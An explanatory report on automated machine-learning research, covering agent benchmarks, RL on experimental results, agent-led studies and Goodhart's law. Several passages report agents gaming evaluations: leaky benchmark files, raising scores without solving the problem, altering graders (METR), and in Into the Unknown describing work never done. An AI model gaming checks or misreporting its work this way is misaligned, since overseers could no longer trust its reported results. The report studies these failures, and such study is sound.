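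OpenAI's PaperBench (2025) tests whether an agent can reproduce the main results of a recent paper by writing the code from scratch. A language model grades the work against a detailed rubric that the paper's authors helped write. The best agent in the original tests scored 21%. The rubric gives partial credit, which is useful in training, but a model's judgment is easier to fool than a measured result.

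*MLRC-Bench* scores agents on seven research competitions by how much of the gap between the baseline and the top human entry they close. The best agent in the first tests closed 9.3%. A language model's ratings of how innovative the agents' methods were didn't match how well the methods performed, which is a reason to prefer measured performance to a model's judgment.

In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tried to get closer to real research by starting from prize-winning and other highlighted papers of 2025. GPT-5 extracted facts about 1,387 candidates, such as whether the code was public and whether the evaluation was objective. Filters based on these facts left 90 papers, from which the researchers chose five by hand, with 39 sub-tasks in all. For each paper, they kept the data, the evaluation code and the older methods used for comparison, but removed the new method.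 The agent has to find its own method that beats the older ones. To check their work, the researchers put the removed method back and confirmed that it scored about what the paper had reported. Agents in early 2026 seldom beat the older methods.

Garikaparthi and colleagues also compiled what an attempt in each collection requires:

| Collection | What the agent does | Basis of the score | GPU memory | Time per attempt | Approximate cost |
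|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | Enters past Kaggle competitions | Medals, by comparison with human entrants | 24 GB | 24 hours | Not listed |
| RE-Bench | Solves hard engineering problems | Measured performance | 640 GB | 8–32 hours | $123 |
| MLGym | Improves a baseline | Measured performance | 640 GB | 30 minutes | $1 |
| PaperBench | Replicates a paper | Rubric | 24 GB | 12 hours | $466 |
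| MLRC-Bench | Enters research competitions | Share of the gap to the top human entry | 48 GB or more | 5 hours | $2 |
| ResearchGym | Finds a new method for a published problem | Measured performance, relative to the paper's method | 12 GB | 12–24 hours | $10–20 |

### Putting scores on one scale

Tasks are scored on different scales, so their scores can't be averaged directly. In one ResearchGym task the removed method reaches 88.0% accuracy, and in another it earns an average of 4,102 points in simulated control problems. An RL algorithm can compare attempts at the same task, but it still has to rescale the scores, or the tasks with the largest numbers will dominate training.

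Garikaparthi and colleagues divide the agent's score by that of the removed method, which can make poor results look good. In the task where the removed method reached 88.0% accuracy, the best of three attempts by GPT-5 reached 80.4%, or 0.91 on this scale. But the strongest of the older methods already scored 86.8%, or 0.99, so the agent did worse than code it was given at the start. MLRC-Bench instead divides the agent's improvement over the older method by the removed method's improvement, which would give about −5 here. That makes the failure obvious but exaggerates its size, because the removed method improved on the older one by only 1.3 percentage points.

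Another option is to measure how far a submission gets from a do-nothing score towards a perfect one. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) lists how much of that distance a gold medal required in several MLE-bench competitions. It was 99.6% in one competition and 10.2% in another, where the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. An agent that got 50% of the way would have done poorly in the first and far exceeded the gold-medal threshold in the second, so the measure is only meaningful when compared with a human result.

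Medals can serve as rewards, but they discard most of the information in a submission's score. In one competition cited by *MLE-World* (2026), 150 teams share a perfect score, so a submission scoring 0.99996 out of 1 wins no medal. No agent won a medal on nine of the study's 17 tasks, so agents rewarded only for medals would have learned nothing from those nine. Medal counts can also reverse a ranking. One agent won twice as many golds as another but placed 10.4 percentile points lower on average. *MLE-World* therefore bases its conclusions on the average percentile among human entrants. Percentile also makes a better reward because it changes with small improvements.

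Even a percentile depends on who the humans were and how they worked. Kaggle entrants often had weeks or months, while an agent usually has a day, but the agent can use techniques invented after an older competition took place. Hiring experts, as METR did, makes it possible to test humans and agents under equal conditions, but it costs far more per task. A published method is a cheap standard to compare with, but it represents one team's success and doesn't show how often a competent team would fail.

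### Keeping the answers out of reach

A score is only informative if the agent can't see the test answers. Kaggle often keeps those answers secret even after a competition ends, so Chan and colleagues usually made new test sets by holding back 10% of the public training data. The agent can check whether its submission has the right format while it works, but it doesn't learn its score. *Humanize MLE Agents* (2026) likewise scores the final submission offline.

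MLGym's "validate" command returns the score on the test set, and the agent can use it any number of times. Frequent feedback helps the agent improve, but it also lets the agent choose a model that scored well by luck. Suppose an agent has 100 classifiers, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and tests them on 1,000 images. If their errors are independent, the highest score will overstate the true accuracy by about 2.4 percentage points. Using one test set for feedback and another for the final score solves this problem.

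MLGym also makes the scorer read-only, so the agent can't change it. This doesn't help if the agent can find the answers elsewhere. OpenAI lists four MLE-bench competitions whose files give away the answers, sometimes obscurely. One asks agents to predict which requests for free pizza succeeded, and the data includes the giver's username where it is known. OpenAI recommends dropping this competition, but *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* still used it in November 2026. OpenAI has postponed fixes until a new version so that existing scores remain comparable. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but training on these competitions would reward the model for looking for leaks.

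Agents may also have been trained on good solutions already, because winners publish them. For MLE-bench, Chan and colleagues disqualify code that is too similar to public Kaggle notebooks. They also rewrote the descriptions to make the competitions harder to recognise, and GPT-4o's medal rate hardly changed, going from 8.5% to 8.4%. This is good evidence that GPT-4o wasn't relying on recognising the competitions, but it provides little evidence about newer models, which have had more chances to train on the same material.

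ResearchGym uses papers that probably appeared after the tested models' training data ended. It also restricts web searches to pages from before October 2024 and blocks 160 addresses connected with the papers. These measures may not protect against later models, whose training data may include the papers. To train its latest model on such tasks, a company would need a steady supply of new ones or unpublished research of its own.

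### Computing time

One pass through MLE-bench at 24 hours per competition takes 1,800 GPU-hours, and OpenAI recommends at least three passes because agents' results vary so much. A training round with eight attempts at each of 1,000 tasks would take 192,000 GPU-hours at 24 hours per attempt, or $192,000 at an assumed price of $1 per GPU-hour. Language-model use would add $80,000 if each attempt spent $10 on it, the limit for most runs in ResearchGym.

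Shortening each attempt to half an hour would cut the same round to 4,000 GPU-hours. *Humanize MLE Agents* gives its agents six hours instead of the usual 24. In *ScienceFlow* (2026), at least one run had won a medal in 35 of the 75 competitions after four hours and in 54 by the end, so a four-hour limit would have missed about a third of the successes. A tight limit also favours methods that produce results quickly and rules out experiments that need a long training run, even when the idea behind them is good.

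### Who builds the environments

AI companies have built several of these collections. OpenAI made MLE-bench and PaperBench, researchers at Meta led MLGym, and two of the three researchers who wrote *ML-AutoResearch* were interns at Microsoft. Chan and colleagues present MLE-bench as a way to measure whether models could accelerate AI research dangerously, but warn that it tests only some of the skills such research requires. They note that real projects often have no clear problem statement, and that working out the right data and metric is part of the job.

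Companies also buy environments. In September 2025 the news site The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. The figure covered all kinds of environments, including imitations of office software, so the amount meant for machine-learning research is unclear. The companies' own code and records of past experiments are good raw material for research environments. They could apply ResearchGym's method to any finished internal project by removing the solution and keeping the evaluation. No outside model would have been trained on the answer.

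There is already a large supply of tasks that merely run, including 555 from one automated pipeline. Careful selection is much slower, and ResearchGym ended up with five tasks from 1,387 papers. ResearchGym describes reliable grading as the main obstacle to adding more, because each scorer has to reproduce the original paper's evaluation faithfully.

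## What does a model learn when it is rewarded for experimental results?

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for the measured results of its own research ideas, which is one direct test of whether AI research is a verifiable domain. The model's ideas improved on average, but its best ideas didn't, and by the end of training it proposed little except two simple changes. Other experiments suggest that much of this failure came from the particular reward and training method.

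### The automated executor

In this study, one model describes an idea in words and an automated executor tests it. A language model turns the idea into changes to an existing codebase. It writes ten versions in parallel, tries up to twice to repair each version that can't be applied to the code, and submits the first that can. A scheduler then finds free GPUs, and a worker program runs the experiment and records the score.

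Si and colleagues used two research problems. The pre-training problem is to improve the training of the small language model from the NanoGPT speedrun. Each run lasts 25 minutes on eight GPUs, and the reward is 1 divided by the final loss. The post-training problem is to improve GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common RL algorithm, for teaching mathematics to a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The reward is accuracy on validation questions, and the baseline scores 48.0%. An idea could be anything from a changed setting to a new architecture. During development, several ideas let the small model see the text it was meant to predict, so the researchers added a final check that reveals the text one piece at a time.

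An idea's score also depends on which model implements it. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 implemented its own ideas, 84% of the post-training ideas and 90% of the pre-training ideas ran successfully. When GPT-5 implemented Claude's ideas, the rates were 42% and 78%.

Si and colleagues first tried evolutionary search, which changes the model's prompt but not its weights. In each of ten rounds, the model proposed 50 or 80 ideas, some of them new and the rest variants of ideas that had beaten the baseline. The best post-training recipe reached 69.4%, against 68.8% for the best student in a Stanford class with the same assignment. This is effectively a tie, since even with 5,000 questions each score would have a standard error of about 0.65 points. The best pre-training recipe cut the time to reach the speedrun's target loss from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, when the human record was 2.1 minutes. Only Claude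 Opus 4.5 kept improving as the search went on, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 stalled early.

### What RL changed

For the RL experiment, Si and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3-30B, with GRPO. Each problem had one fixed prompt, which contained the baseline code and a request for improvements. Each round tested 256 post-training ideas on 256 GPUs, or 128 pre-training ideas on 1,024 GPUs. Ideas that failed to run scored 0.

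Average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds of post-training ideas and from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds of pre-training ideas. The best reward in each round fluctuated without a clear upward trend.

Most of the rise in the average reward may have come from more ideas running. The pre-training baseline has a loss of 3.255, so an idea that ran and only matched it would have received a reward of 0.307. If every idea that ran had received that reward, averages of 0.194 and 0.246 would mean that 63% and 80% of ideas ran. The best recipe from the evolutionary search, with a loss of 3.141, would have received 0.318. Getting the code to run therefore raised the reward about 27 times as much as going from the baseline to that recipe. Si and colleagues describe the change as a fall in average loss from 5.150 to 4.066, but these numbers are almost exactly 1 divided by the average rewards,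 so they appear to include the failed runs.

Before the model was rewarded for experimental results, 51 of its 128 pre-training ideas were one of two simple changes. One replaces the network's method of rescaling its internal numbers (RMSNorm) with a similar method (LayerNorm). The other averages the network's weights over several points in training. After 68 rounds of reward, 119 of 128 ideas were one of these two changes.

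The model also reasoned much less before answering, whereas RL on mathematics has tended to lengthen reasoning. Ideas that followed long reasoning more often failed to run. Si and colleagues suspect that these ideas were more complex, and that the model therefore received more reward by thinking less and proposing something simple.

Si and colleagues tried three remedies for the post-training problem. Showing the model ideas from the previous round brought no clear gain. Rewarding longer output kept the reasoning from getting shorter, but the total reward no longer rose. Penalising similarity to earlier ideas kept the ideas varied, but those ideas became no more effective than in the main run. The researchers stopped these attempts early, so the results are only weak evidence that such remedies can't work.

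### The average and the best

A company looking for a better training method can discard its failures and use the one idea that works. The value of its search therefore depends on the best result, which can come from a kind of idea that usually fails.

Suppose a safe idea always gains 1, while a risky idea gains 10 one time in twenty and otherwise nothing, for an average of 0.5. After 20 attempts, the best safe result is still 1, but there is a 64% chance that at least one risky idea has gained 10, so the expected best risky result is 6.4. The expected best result is higher for risky ideas after only three attempts.

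Ordinary RL maximises the average reward. If the model proposes safe and risky ideas equally often, the average is 0.75. A safe idea scores 0.25 above that. A risky idea scores 0.75 below it nineteen times out of twenty and 9.25 above it one time in twenty, so it averages 0.25 below. Training therefore tends to make safe ideas more common, whatever the current mix, and the average reward is highest when every idea is safe.

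GRPO can make the problem worse, because it also divides each score's distance from the average by the spread of scores in the group. In a group of four safe and four risky ideas, all the risky ideas fail 81% of the time. The spread is then small, and after the division each safe idea gets +1 and each risky one −1. When one risky idea succeeds, the spread is large, and the division reduces that idea's lead over the average from 8.25 to 2.6. With this mix, GRPO would favour the safe ideas however much a success was worth, even if the risky ideas were far better on average. The groups of 128 and 256 in the Stanford study weaken this bias, but it returns once risky ideas become rare.

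### Training for the best result

Researchers can change the objective. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, train a model on a single problem, such as writing a faster kernel, and keep only the best solution it finds. They use an objective that gives extra weight to high rewards. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) writes it in a form equivalent to:

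**J = (1/β) × ln E[exp(βR)]**

Here *R* is the reward and E is the average over attempts. When β is close to 0, *J* is the ordinary average, and as β grows, *J* approaches the maximum. In the example above, β = 0.5 gives the safe kind of idea a value of 1 and the risky kind a value of 4.2. A large β can make early training unstable, while a small β gives too little signal later. The method therefore adjusts β during training.

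The method also starts new attempts from promising earlier solutions. Using OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, it produced a kernel that ran in 1,161 microseconds on an H100, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry in a public competition. Yuksekgonul and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. They timed the kernels from this test on their own system, so the full method's time there differs slightly from the competition result.

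| Training objective | Builds on earlier solutions | Best running time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the maximum | Yes | 1,203 |
| Average reward | Yes | 1,986 |
| No training | Yes | 2,061 |
| Favours the maximum | No | 5,274 |
| Average reward | No | 5,329 |
| No training | No | 5,352 |

Building on earlier solutions made the largest difference. When the model was already doing that, training on average reward added little, while training for the maximum cut the time by about 40%. These results come from one kernel problem, but they may help explain the Stanford failure. The main RL run there used average reward and always started from the baseline. The remedy that showed the model earlier ideas still used average reward, and in the kernel experiment that combination did only slightly better than no training.

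A related objective, max@k, scores a set of *k* attempts by the best one. With *k* = 20, the two kinds of idea in the example would be worth 1 and 6.4. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) and *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (2026) study this type of objective.

Favouring the maximum score also favours luck, because if two ideas are equally good on average, the one with more variable measurements will more often produce the top score. This matters little for kernel timings but a lot for small training runs, whose losses are noisier. A laboratory would have to repeat the top-scoring training runs before rewarding them.

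### Attempts of different lengths

Attempts at machine-learning tasks can take less than a second or many hours. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, found that this variation distorts training when a system runs many attempts in parallel and learns from each as it finishes. Suppose equal numbers of machines run programs that take one minute and programs that take ten. The one-minute programs will return ten times as many results per hour and so cause ten times as many updates.

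In the Kaggle competition about requests for free pizza, a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, ended up writing a simple linear classifier that ran in under a second, although slower methods scored higher. Yang and colleagues corrected for the bias toward fast programs by multiplying each update by the time the attempt took. The model then found slower and better methods, though its programs still tended to get faster as training continued.

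*Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Tian and Yang, 2026) deliberately penalizes running time. It replaces the reward *r* with *r* − *ρδ*, where *δ* is the running time and *ρ* is an estimate of the reward per second of good attempts. If *ρ* were 0.001, a score of 0.84 after 100 seconds would give a reward of 0.74, and a score of 0.80 after 10 seconds would give 0.79. The penalty would also favor a program that crashed on its first line, because it would use almost no time. Tian and Yang therefore treat every failure as if it had run for the full time limit and give it a reward of −10.

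Across 22 competitions from MLE-bench, this raised the scores of a 4-billion-parameter model by an average of 19.2% over ordinary RL with the same time budget, excluding the tasks with the largest and smallest gains. In one task, identifying who wrote horror stories, ordinary RL produced a solution that trained 1,200 decision trees in 13 seconds, while the new method produced a simple word-count classifier that scored much better and took 5 seconds. Tian and Yang measured the average score across attempts, so the result doesn't show whether the best attempts improved. Counting time against an attempt also makes more sense for engineering than for research, where a valuable idea may show its advantage only in a long experiment.

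### Partial credit

A program that trains a good model but saves its predictions in the wrong place would normally receive the same reward as one that can't load the data. Yang and colleagues instead start a failed program at −10 and add 0.1 for each stage it completes, such as loading the data or training the model. A valid submission receives its actual score. An untrained copy of the model inserts the print statements that record each stage, because the model in training could otherwise learn to print the messages without doing the work.

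With both changes, Qwen2.5-3B scored 22% higher on average than Claude 3.5 Sonnet across 12 competitions. But the comparison favors the small model, because Yang and colleagues trained a separate copy of it for each competition and reported the best of 128 attempts according to the final grader.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, reward quality in steps. They run several baseline methods, from simple to complex, and use the scores as milestones, so an agent can earn some reward for beating a weak baseline even if it is far from the best result. Their tasks use artificial datasets of only 50 to 200 examples, which cuts the average running time of a program from nearly 200 seconds to under 15. Models trained this way won between 20% and 67% more medals on real competitions than models that had learned by imitation. What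 the models learned on tiny datasets evidently carries over to ordinary ones, but this training can't reward methods that only work with a lot of data.

### Training on many tasks

*AceGRPO* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a version of Qwen3-30B on 134 competitions and tested it on 22 others. The untrained model won medals in 27% of attempts. Training with ordinary GRPO raised this to 35%, a gain of fewer than two medals per pass through the 22 competitions. The paper's own method, AceGRPO, reached 52%.

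AceGRPO uses every unfinished program as the starting point for a later exercise, which is to repair the program if it crashes or improve it if it works. The algorithm chooses starting points where recent attempts had varied scores and room to improve, since the model learns nothing when all attempts score alike. The reward combines the new program's percentile among human entrants with the share of the remaining distance to the top that it covers. Going from the 90th to the 95th percentile, for example, covers half of that distance.

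Greater reliability explains only part of the gain. The untrained model produced a valid submission in 85% of attempts and the trained one in all of them. If the trained model's valid submissions had won medals only as often as the untrained model's, its medal rate would have been 32%. The other 20 percentage points of the gain must come from better solutions. The trained model also kept improving its work throughout the 12 hours allowed, while the untrained model mostly stopped after six. RL on experimental results can therefore teach machine-learning engineering that carries over to new competitions, at least when a person has already chosen the goal and the metric.

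### Which faults belong to RL

RL makes high-scoring behaviour more common, so it always reduces variety to some extent. How much variety a model can lose without harm depends on the tasks. In the Stanford experiment, each problem had one fixed prompt, and a model that always gave the same good answer would have scored well, but two ideas would not be enough for a thousand different research problems. The preference for average results comes from the objective, while the strong preference for simple ideas came largely from scoring every failed implementation as 0. With a more capable programming model, more of the complex ideas would run.

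The size of the model may also have contributed. Before RL began, about 40% of Qwen3-30B's pre-training ideas were already one of the two simple changes, so it had little variety to start with. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained two models with the same method, gpt-oss-120b broke the record on a mathematical problem posed by Paul Erdős, while an 8-billion-parameter model fell just short of the previous record. But AceGRPO improved a model the same size as the one in the Stanford study, so a model that small can still learn useful engineering from experimental results.

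Experiments would still be expensive with a better objective. The 68 rounds on a single pre-training problem would take up to 29,000 GPU-hours, or about $73,000 at an assumed $2.50 per GPU-hour. None of these studies trained a leading model on many different research problems, with an objective that favours the best result, and then tested its ideas on new problems.

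## How well do AI agents do research when people set the goal and the metric?

AI agents can outperform skilled researchers on some machine-learning problems when people have chosen the goal and a program can score each attempt. They have done much worse where published methods are already strong, and have so far failed on questions where they had to work out themselves what would count as an answer. Unlike the models in the RL experiments, these agents had no extra training for the problems.

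### Faster training code

Anthropic gives each model it releases code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Data Science Dojo, a training company, reports that a later model, Claude Mythos 5, achieved a speedup of 69.61 times on a task of this kind.

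These multiples depend on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading them as real-world training speedups. Experts have worked on the training code of leading laboratories for years, so it has far less inefficiency to remove. The comparison between Claude models is more informative because they all did the same task. The comparison with people only covers speedups of up to 4 times, and people can go much further with more time. In the NanoGPT speedrun, which started from different code, competitors reached a speedup of about 33 times in roughly two years.

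### Weak-to-strong supervision

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the less routine problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's guidance. AI safety researchers study this because people may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves.

In the main experiment, the models had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. A small model labelled the training examples, making some mistakes, and a model eight times its size had to learn from those labels. The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

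**score = (student − floor) / (ceiling − floor)**

The floor is the weak teacher's performance, and the ceiling is the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a student that reached 64.6% would score 0.23 and one that reached 79.4% would score 0.97.

Two of the study's researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best scored 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked in parallel and shared findings on a forum, for a total of 800 hours and a cost of about $18,000. One of their methods, which scored 0.75, checks how well each of the teacher's labels fits the strong model's internal representation of similar examples, then trains the strong model only on the half that fit best. Wen and colleagues report that the agents succeeded in many directions that the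 researchers had expected to fail.

The agents had several advantages over the two researchers. They put in many more hours than two people could in a week, and they started with the researchers' code for the older methods. In its summary of the study, Anthropic describes the agents' work as "five further days" on top of the first seven. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the test score each time, so some of the 0.97 may come from tuning to the test data. They also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem.

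Results on other data are therefore better evidence. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on judging mathematics answers and 0.47 on judging code, according to Import AI's *Automating alignment research; safety study of a Chinese model; HiFloat4* (2026), a newsletter issue that quotes Anthropic. The code score was still twice the human result. A second method worked on mathematics but failed on code, because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse for code.

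Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method, which had scored 0.78 in the small experiment and wasn't the agents' best, improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. It needs the strong model to start with a fairly clear preference between the two answers, and on production data that preference was too weak. The researchers suspect that they asked for the preference in the wrong way, since they only tried making the model reply with a single letter. One failed attempt doesn't show that the other methods would fail too, but the agents' methods have so far worked only on small models.

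Besides setting the problem and the score, people gave each agent a different, loosely described direction to start from. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on the same few approaches and ended with a lower score. But more detailed guidance made agents do worse, whether they had to follow a fixed workflow or choose from a list of specific ideas that Claude had written beforehand.

### Searching for better code

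Other systems turn this kind of trial and error into a systematic search. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that a person writes the instructions, a starting program and an evaluator for Google's AlphaEvolve. Language models then modify the best programs found so far, and the system keeps some variety among the programs so that the search doesn't settle on one kind too early.

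The survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) credits AlphaEvolve with new, provably correct algorithms and lists uses in data-centre scheduling, matrix-multiplication kernels and circuit design. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), AlphaEvolve mostly evolved programs that search for mathematical objects. The language model, which takes a lot of compute, then only has to write a good search program, which can run many times with little compute.

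In Andrej Karpathy's much simpler autoresearch, one agent edits 630 lines of code that train a small language model, runs a short experiment and keeps the changes that help. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that it ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster. About 97% of the experiments produced no improvement, and each improvement was worth about half a percent on average. Few researchers would have the patience for that, but it works when each failure takes about four minutes and a program can detect it. Critics objected that automated tuning of this kind is years old. Karpathy replied that the earlier methods were far weaker because they had no language model that could write arbitrary code and learn from previous experiments.

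AIDE², from the company Weco AI, applies the same idea to the research agent itself. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two loops. In the inner loop, an agent improves code for a set of engineering and algorithm tasks. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the first one's code, and the system keeps a rewrite only if it raises the average score on data the first agent never sees. Every version uses the same language model and budget.

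In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. The average score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. Two other runs kept only two and four rewrites. The final agent from the main run also matched or beat the human-built one on four benchmarks that were not used in the selection. One of these was about weather forecasting, which none of the selection tasks involved.

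The most notable changes are to the agent's search strategy and its prompts. The original agent always built on its highest-scoring program, while the final one divides its effort among five strategies. The final agent also reads a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full history. The summary made typical prompts between 7 and about 50 times shorter on the four benchmarks, which can leave money for more attempts.

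Self-improvement can compound only if the improved agent is also better at improving agents. Srikanth and colleagues tested this by putting an agent from the middle of the main run in charge of the outer loop for three new runs and the human-built agent in charge for three others. The average final score was 0.780 with the improved agent and 0.782 with the human-built one. With only three runs each, the test could easily have missed a modest advantage for either agent.

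Weco has also entered an agent called Aiden in Parameter Golf, OpenAI's small-model contest. In a talk published by the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026), Weco says that Aiden set seven records in about 22 days, while the most successful human set three. Aiden and the human entrants could read and build on each other's entries.

### When the existing methods are already strong

ResearchGym also has a fixed score, but the agents Garikaparthi and colleagues tested did badly on it. An agent running GPT-5 beat the strongest older method in one of 15 runs and completed only 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. The successful run was on a task about explaining predictions from time series. On one measure, the agent scored 0.589, above the 0.463 of the method the researchers had removed. On the task's other measure, its best score was 0.525, below the 0.573 of an older method.

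Garikaparthi and colleagues continued the best run on each task for another 12 hours with another $10, and most of these runs made no further progress. They also told the agent the main idea of the removed method. In one task, that idea was to generate artificial experience for an RL system. The agent described the idea correctly in its plan, but its generator never produced any data, and the agent scored 71, compared with about 4,100 for the original method. The agents' own ideas were repetitive, with more than 20 runs on one task following the same recipe, but these tests suggest that poor execution held the agents back more than a lack of ideas did.

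GPT-5 is well behind current models, and newer agents have much less trouble with execution. Even so, ResearchGym would still be harder than the tasks on which agents have excelled, for two reasons. First, the older methods are strong. In one task, even the removed method improved on them by little more than a percentage point, whereas Anthropic's starting code could be made to run 52 times as fast. Second, ResearchGym's agents got much less feedback. They made about eight scored attempts at the main sub-task in a typical run, while autoresearch made 700.

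### Questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions without a fixed score to optimize. The questions came from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet published. The first was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The second was about detecting when the data in a table no longer resembles the data a model has seen before. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to GPUs to write a paper. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as conference submissions and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

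The agents did the engineering well. They repaired faulty GPU setups and ran hundreds of experiments, and the graders found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own. The agents did worse after early tests of those hypotheses failed. On the data question, the agent gave up six approaches within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial examples. It never tried a fundamentally new approach in the remaining 110 hours, and instead wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this "a huge leap".

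The agents could get reviews from other AI systems while they worked. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision and raised many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that such reviews could be used as a training reward. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewer would have recognised a good one.

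Two questions are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the researchers have also said publicly that runaway self-improvement is unlikely to come soon. These biases probably don't explain the rejections, since the AI reviewers found many of the same faults. A second attempt at the data question, using GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, repeated most of the failures. The requirement to submit a paper may have mattered more, because an agent that had found nothing couldn't just report that.

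*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) tested newer models on a larger set of problems from physics, chemistry, quantum computing and scientific machine learning. Ten scientists proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers and listed the conditions each one had to meet. Nine agents attempted every problem, and none of the 135 submissions met all the conditions. Of these, 114 failed an honesty check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's own records. GPT-6 Astra passed this check on 11 of the 15 problems, but six of the nine agents never passed it.

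About half of these problems had no single metric to improve. One was to find where a theory of laser plasmas stops making correct predictions. But agents also failed on the others, where the goal was to beat an existing method on a clear measure. A submission failed if it missed even one condition, so some of the 135 may still contain useful science. The honesty failures are harder to excuse, because the agents knew the rules in advance.

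### Building the test

The score is probably a large part of why agents succeeded on weak-to-strong supervision but failed on the two NeurIPS questions. In the weak-to-strong study, an agent could train a model in under two hours and learn how far its idea had closed the gap. On the NeurIPS questions, an agent whose test failed had to decide whether the idea was wrong or the test was too weak, and it usually rejected the idea too soon. Better models don't explain the difference, because the agents that failed used Claude Opus 4.8, which is newer than the Opus 4.6 used in the weak-to-strong study. Money alone doesn't explain it either, since those agents left most of their budget unspent.

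In the weak-to-strong study, people built the test, which is a substantial part of research. Wen and colleagues chose models that were quick to train but differed enough in ability to leave a gap worth closing. They also removed patterns that would have given answers away, for instance by making correct and incorrect programs equally common at every level of difficulty. They conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations.

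Someone could have turned the data question into a similar task by collecting real cases of changed data and scoring each detector on how many it caught and how often it raised a false alarm. The persona question would be harder to convert because part of the problem is deciding which traits are worth studying.

Karpathy expects every leading laboratory to have swarms of agents tune small models and then try the best ideas on larger ones, with people contributing "on the edges" if at all. In that kind of work, one good test can be used for thousands of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work on leading models is tuning of this kind and how much depends on open-ended research.

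## What goes wrong when automated research optimises loss and benchmark scores?

When thousands of experiments use the same test, some score well because of luck or flaws in the test. A search that keeps the highest scores keeps these results along with the real improvements. The economist Charles Goodhart described a similar problem in monetary policy in 1975, observing that statistical regularities tend to collapse once they are used for control. Marilyn Strathern's later wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," is the version of Goodhart's law that people usually quote.

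### Four ways a score and a goal come apart

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that can break the link between a goal and its proxy metric: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever ideas are selected using an imperfect measurement, because the ideas with the highest scores also tend to have the luckiest errors. If a laboratory trains a small model with 50 learning-rate schedules and keeps the one with the lowest loss, that schedule is probably both better and luckier than average.

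Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation moves into a region where the score and the goal are no longer correlated. For example, a program might score web pages by how closely they resemble encyclopaedia articles. Training on the higher-scoring half might improve a model, but training on only the top 0.1% could make it worse, because those pages might be nearly identical entries about small villages.

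In causal Goodhart, the score and the goal rise together because a third factor raises both, so raising the score directly does not advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) discusses this for reward models, which learn to predict people's ratings of a chatbot's answers. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to score long answers highly, and selecting for high scores then produces longer answers that are no better. Training on imitations of benchmark questions can likewise raise scores without a matching gain in ability.

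Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent whose aims differ from those of the people who set the metric. For example, a coding agent might alter the program that grades it. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (2022) says its results probably don't cover such behaviour, because the models it studied weren't capable enough, but warns that later models might be. Less than three years later, METR found such behaviour in tests of AI research skills.

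### The best of a hundred ideas

The regressional effect is simple enough to calculate. Suppose that

**M = G + ε**

where *M* is the measured gain from an idea, *G* is its true gain and ε is noise. *G* and ε are independent, and both follow bell curves around zero with the same variance. If an idea has a measured gain of 2, then *G* and ε add up to 2. Since they have the same distribution, each contributes 1 on average, so the expected true gain is half the measured one. When the variances differ, the rule becomes:

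**E[G | M] = M × σ_G² / (σ_G² + σ_ε²)**

If the noise has half the standard deviation of the true gains, for instance, the expected true gain is 80% of the measured one.

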